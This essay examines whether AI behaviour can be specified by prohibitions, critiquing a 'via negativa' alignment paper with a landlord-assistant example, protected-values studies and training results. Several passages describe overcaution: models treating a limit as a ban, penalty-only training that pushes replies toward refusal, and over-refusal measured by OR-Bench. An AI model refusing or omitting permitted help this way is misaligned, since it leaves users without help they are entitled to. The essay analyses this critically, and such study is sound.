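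In another experiment, the models had to use a given word exactly once. Among the six models in the main comparison, the success rate fell from 77.4% with a positive instruction to 44.3% with an "avoid" version, mainly because the models left the word out. They seem to have treated a limit as a ban. In practice, a landlord's AI assistant that made the same mistake might respond to "avoid keeping footage for anything other than seven days" by keeping no footage.

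These tests cover instructions that a model reads while it works, but a constitution's principles affect training differently. A judge can pick the reply that reveals the least private information without having to withhold any itself. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why negative instructions backfire, emphasises that understanding a prohibition and obeying it are separate abilities. A model may recognise what it shouldn't say and still say it, so the same prohibition could work well in training but poorly as an instruction to the finished model.

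Models seem to follow prohibitions much better after training aimed at them. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) tested three models that control robots on instructions such as putting clothes in a basket "but not the socks". Researchers had fine-tuned the models only on instructions without exceptions. Two of the models succeeded in at most 12% of attempts at any task with an exception, and the third in at most 52%. Training aimed at this weakness raised overall success to about 88%, even though it included no demonstrations of tasks with exceptions. In one set of trials, successes rose from 31 to 222 out of 250 attempts, and the robots followed ordinary instructions about as well as before.

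## The argument that an AI can be specified by what people reject

If training can teach a model to obey prohibitions, a developer might try to build a whole specification out of them. Quan Cheng argues for something close to this in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (March 2026), saying that developers should try to learn what people reject instead of what they prefer. The paper offers a theory to explain other people's results and reports no new experiments.

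### Cheng's premises

The argument has four steps:

1. Whether one reply is better than another depends on who is asking and why, and on many qualities at once, such as accuracy, tone and length. No finite set of rules or examples can capture all of this.
2. Whether a reply is wrong is a simpler matter. Errors and violations are discrete, anyone can check for them one at a time, and they don't change with the context.
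3. Each prohibition removes some replies from the set a model may give, and no later prohibition puts them back.
4. So after enough prohibitions, almost any reply that is left will be acceptable.

Cheng borrows the asymmetry from Popper's philosophy of science, in which one counterexample can refute a general claim that no number of confirming cases can prove. Cheng also borrows the example of chess grandmasters, who usually win by not losing.

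The theory is also meant to explain why models become sycophantic. Annotators tend to like replies that agree with them, so a model trained on their preferences learns to agree. Cheng thinks more preference data can't fix this, because the problem is asking which reply is better. But annotators who compare two replies pick the better one and reject the worse one with the same click. Someone who enjoys agreement may also call the reply that contradicted her "wrong".

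Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and an appropriate tone may be hard to specify by what people reject, so developers would still need preference data for those. Prohibitions would cover safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency.

### Ten replies and three prohibitions

A small case makes the steps easier to check. A tenant asks her building's AI assistant what happened to a parcel that vanished from the hallway. The camera footage shows a neighbour's visitor walking off with it at 3:10, perhaps by mistake. The landlord has given the assistant three prohibitions:

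- **A:** Do not tell a tenant who visits the neighbours.
- **B:** Do not say anything false.
- **C:** Do not call anyone a thief.

Suppose the assistant has only ten possible replies.

| Reply | Breaks |
|---|---|
| 1. Names the visitor who took the parcel | A |
| 2. Sends the whole afternoon's footage | A |
| 3. Names the visitor and calls him a thief | A, C |
| 4. Claims that the courier never came | B |
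| 5. Claims that the camera was off | B |
| 6. Calls whoever took the parcel a thief | C |
| 7. Says that somebody picked it up at 3:10 and offers to alert the landlord | None |
| 8. Explains how to report a lost parcel to the courier | None |
| 9. "I can't help with that" | None |
| 10. Gives a recipe for onion soup | None |

Prohibition A leaves seven of the ten replies, adding B leaves five, and adding C leaves four. The set shrinks each time, as Cheng predicts in the third step. This helps somewhat, because a tenant given a random reply would now get the best one, reply 7, one time in four instead of one time in ten.

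The conclusion still doesn't follow, because two of the four remaining replies are useless. Prohibitions raise the share of acceptable replies only if they remove a larger share of the bad replies than of the good ones. If the landlord added "do not describe what the camera recorded", he would rule out reply 7, which is a good one, and still allow the useless reply about soup.

Cheng would answer that a model's general competence with language covers what the prohibitions leave out. That is reasonable for the soup recipe, which no decent model would offer. It is less convincing for reply 9, because a refusal is fluent, polite and common, and breaks no prohibition on this list or on most others.

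The landlord could add "do not refuse a reasonable request". This is phrased as a prohibition, but it requires helpfulness, and someone has to decide which requests are reasonable. That depends on who is asking and why, which is the problem prohibitions were supposed to avoid.

### Wrong in one conversation and fine in another

Cheng's best example of a stable error is the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany. Outside fiction, that is wrong whoever is asking. But the paper's list of checkable violations also includes revealing private information, and whether that is wrong depends heavily on the context. Reply 7 is harmless when the tenant gets it. If her violent former husband has logged into her account to find out when she comes home, "somebody picked it up at 3:10" could put her in danger. Reply 1 breaks prohibition A, but nobody would mind if the neighbour had asked the assistant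 to pass on her visitor's name.

People also reject replies for reasons that are matters of degree. The annotator who disliked the answer about a "flurk" found it dismissive, and no checker can settle that with a yes or a no. Some positive rules, such as "reply in the user's language", can be checked with a yes or a no. A rule seems to be easy to check when it is concrete, whether it is positive or negative. Popper's comparison of concrete evils with abstract goods had the same weakness as this argument.

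The list of prohibitions may also never be finished, if Alves, Koch and Unkelbach are right that bad things are more varied than good ones.

### Prohibitions that conflict

Cheng calls prohibitions "cumulative and non-conflicting" because a new one never permits what an earlier one ruled out. That is true, but prohibitions can still conflict by together ruling out every option. If the landlord adds "do not hide evidence of a theft from the victim", no permitted reply is left, because only replies 1, 2 and 3 give the tenant the evidence and prohibition A has already removed all three.

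A defender could object that the new rule is really a command to act, phrased as a prohibition. But if prohibitions may only forbid actions, an assistant that does nothing obeys all of them, so they can never conflict and can never rule out refusing everything. If prohibitions may also forbid failures to act, they can rule out refusals, but then they can conflict and somebody has to weigh one against another. I can't see a version of the argument that avoids both problems.

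People face the same problem with their own absolute rules. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied values that people say they would never trade for anything else, especially money. In five studies, when people refused to trade a value, they also tended to think the amount of harm made no difference, feel a personal duty not to take part in it, get angry at the idea of a trade-off, and tell themselves that no trade-off was needed. Baron and Spranca argue that this is because these values come from rules about actions rather than judgements about outcomes.

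Absolute rules mostly forbid actions. *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* argues that those that require action are fairly rare because they could create infinite obligations. A landlord can obey "never reveal a visitor" without effort, but obeying "never let a parcel go missing" could take up all his time.

### How "never" turns a weight into a rule

The wording of a harm question is risky because it can turn a strong preference into an absolute rule. If a landlord asks a tenant "What should the camera never be used for?", he writes down the answer as a rule because the question contains the word "never". If he asks "What should the camera do for you?", he writes down an ordinary wish. When he puts both answers into one specification, the rule always overrides the wish, however small the harm and however large the benefit.

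A single absolute answer can also decide the outcome for everyone. If nine tenants give their visitors' privacy a weight of 40 and the tenth gives it an infinite weight, the average is infinite. Baron and Leshner (2000) point out this problem in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* and add that two people with opposite absolute values can make a decision impossible.

They also tested whether people mean it when they say no benefit could justify an action. In their first experiment, 50 students considered 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes made by children. The students called 57% of them unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. When asked to think of a benefit that would justify these actions, they came up with one for about half of them, but gave up only about 10% of their absolute rules as a result.

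A later experiment controlled for people changing their minds. The share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% for actions people had to find exceptions to, but hardly changed for the others (46% and 47%). People were also less absolute when the harm was small or unlikely.

People often saw no moral problem in choosing between two absolute values. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being president of the United States and having to cut government programmes. When they had wanted to protect both programmes, they considered neither cut immoral in 66% of cases. In 23% of cases they said that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12% for programmes they hadn't protected.

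Other studies suggest that whether people treat a rule as absolute depends on the situation they have in mind. Berman and Kupor (2020) found that people refuse to trade harm for benefits when they can avoid harm altogether, but are willing to do more harm for more benefit once some harm is unavoidable. *Protected values and omission bias* (1999) reports that some people will sacrifice a value more readily to prevent a loss than to make a gain.

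"Never" therefore often means "not in any case I was thinking of", and a model that takes it literally will apply it in cases where the person would have made an exception. Some people do mean it literally, though. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, which used environmental scenarios, people with strong protected values gave the same answers whether the outcomes were framed positively or negatively, while people with few such values were easily swayed. A sincere "never" may therefore be one of the most consistent answers a pollster can get. In the same paper, protected values were linked more to duties to act than to prohibitions, which contradicts the earlier studies.

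The landlord can find out which kind he has by asking each tenant whether she would allow any exceptions. If she says "unless someone has been attacked", he should record either a heavy weight or a rule that includes that exception.

### Penalising wrong answers in mathematics

Cheng's case also rests on experiments in which developers trained models mainly or entirely on bad examples. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking one. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model try each of 7,500 mathematics problems several times, and a program checked the answers. One version of the training only made right answers more likely, while another only made wrong answers less likely. The table shows the results on new problems from the same collection.

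| Training | Right on the first try (%) | Right at least once in 256 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Rewarding right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Penalising wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both (PPO, a standard method) | 76.6 | 96.3 |

Training on penalties alone did nearly as well as the standard method on the model's first try, and better than training on rewards alone. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is because a reward makes the model more likely to repeat the solution it has just found and less likely to produce other good ones, while a penalty makes one wrong solution less likely and the rest more likely, especially those that were already likely. The method refines what a model has already learned and teaches it little that is new. Performance dropped when they trained on penalties alone for hundreds of steps, but not when they also kept rewards at a tenth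 of their usual strength.

The result supports Cheng's point that a capable model can improve a lot without anyone showing it a good answer. But the checking program could mark 6 wrong only because it had the correct answer, 7, so the penalties came from a complete positive specification. The program would also mark a refusal as wrong, just as a grandmaster who never moves loses on time in chess.

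Replies about values can't be checked against an answer key, and people who are looking for harm will usually accept a refusal. Suppose the tenant's assistant starts by giving the six forbidden replies 60% of the time, the best reply 5%, the advice about the courier 10%, the refusal 24% and the soup 1%. If penalties eliminate the forbidden replies and the others keep their proportions, each becomes two and a half times as likely. The best reply rises to 12.5%, but the refusal to 60%. The real update would probably favour the refusal even more, because the update increases the probability of likely alternatives the most. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether their method would work on subjective tasks.

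Even in mathematics, a "wrong" label is less decisive than Cheng supposes when he writes that it "decisively excludes a region" of possible replies. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) reports on a model trained to imitate 19,000 solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. It scored almost 32 points higher on a competition test than the developer's own instruction-tuned version, and only 5 to 10 points lower than a model trained on correct solutions. The wrong solutions evidently contained many good steps. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) also stresses that the quality of the bad examples matters, and cites evidence that models learn more from near misses than from random mistakes.

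### Training on replies that people disliked

In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) report an experiment that bears more directly on values. They cite Rozin and Royzman's work on negativity bias as a reason to expect that people can identify bad replies more easily than good ones. In existing data sets, the replies people approved were often hardly less harmful than the ones they rejected, so the researchers kept only the rejected replies, for about 14,000 prompts.

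Training the model only to make the rejected replies less likely barely improved its safety. Its harmfulness score, where lower is better, fell from 1.36 to 1.21, and GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's only 20% of the time. Duan and colleagues got much better results by also training the model towards replies it had generated itself. The harmfulness score then fell to −4.27, and GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies 62% of the time.

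However, the researchers got these replies by prompting the model with instructions that included moral ones. Without those instructions, harmfulness was 1.09, close to where it started. So although the method needs no human examples of good replies, someone still has to tell the model to be good.

Helpfulness also fell, from −11.86 to −13.17 on a scale where higher is better. In a test with another model, adding high-quality examples of good replies hardly changed harmfulness but raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78. This fits Cheng's concession that people can't specify helpfulness by rejection, but it fits the full argument less well, because the version that failed was trained on rejected replies alone.

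### Is KTO loss-averse?

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took a training method directly from prospect theory. KTO is short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, and it needs only a thumbs up or a thumbs down for each reply, not a comparison between two. For each reply, *r* measures how much more likely training has made it, and *z*₀ is the reference point, an estimate of how far the model has shifted overall. The value of a reply is:

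λ_D · σ(β(*r* − *z*₀)) if people liked it

λ_U · σ(β(*z*₀ − *r*)) if people disliked it

The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how steeply its output changes. Training increases the total value, which makes liked replies more common and disliked ones rarer. The two λs set how much liked and disliked replies count, so a loss-averse version would have a larger λ for disliked replies.

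Cheng describes KTO as weighted by loss aversion and takes this as a sign that bad labels carry more information than good ones. But the λs that weight good and bad examples are both 1 by default, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call "loss-neutral". They generally recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With equal numbers of each, that corresponds to a loss aversion coefficient between about 0.67 and 1, meaning no loss aversion or the reverse of it.

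Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried a loss-averse setting, in which bad examples counted twice as much as good ones. The model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 30.5, and its school mathematics score fell from 53.5 to 47.0. Counting good examples twice as much also lowered both scores, to 45.3 and 43.0, so rough balance seems to work best. The researchers suggest that extra weight on bad examples may suit tasks like preventing toxic language, where avoiding the worst outputs matters more.

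One of their results is more favorable to Cheng's argument, because it suggests that a developer needs few good examples. They could discard up to 90% of the good examples and still outperform a popular method that uses full comparisons, but they had to give each remaining good example about 13 times the weight of a bad one.

### A few bans and a long account of good judgement

Cheng treats Anthropic's constitutional method as the template for the future, arguing that its principles mostly state what a model should not do. That was roughly true of Anthropic's older list of principles, but the AI judge used them to pick the better of two replies, which is a preference comparison rather than a yes-or-no check.

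Anthropic has since moved further from Cheng's proposal. Its 2026 constitution for Claude contains some absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, such as never providing meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). But Askell and colleagues explain that most of the document describes factors and priorities for Claude to weigh, much as an employer trusts experienced professionals to use their judgement instead of a checklist. Yuval Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that many parts offer broad principles rather than clear-cut rules, though they come with examples, a ranking of priorities and a distinction between strong and weak duties.

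Anthropic's reasons match the toy case fairly well. Anthropic agrees that firm rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but thinks they work badly in situations nobody anticipated. The constitution also acknowledges that Claude can always satisfy every hard constraint by refusing, but that refusing may still conflict with its other values.

Refusing too often is a problem in practice, as Anthropic's over-cautious early models showed. Researchers now test for it with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. In 2024 Justin Cui and colleagues built a large collection of such prompts, called OR-Bench, and found that models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too. Newer models may distinguish the two better.

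Annotators may not notice the problem on their own. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) found in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* that people often judge a harmful failure to act less harshly than an equally harmful action, even when the intentions are the same. An annotator may therefore blame an assistant that lies to a tenant but not one that refuses to help her get a parcel back, even if she loses as much either way.

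An absolute ban makes the most sense where weighing harms and benefits would nearly always give the same answer. Suppose one request in 10,000 for a certain kind of biological advice comes from someone who would do a million times as much harm as an honest user would gain. If an honest user's gain is one unit, refusing all 10,000 requests gives up 9,999 units of benefit and prevents a million units of harm. Suppose instead that one request in 1,000 for the time a parcel disappeared comes from a stalker, who would do 100 times as much harm as an honest tenant would gain. Refusing all 1,000 gives up 999 units of benefit to prevent 100 units of harm. The landlord would do better to let his assistant answer and tell it which signs of a stalker to look for.
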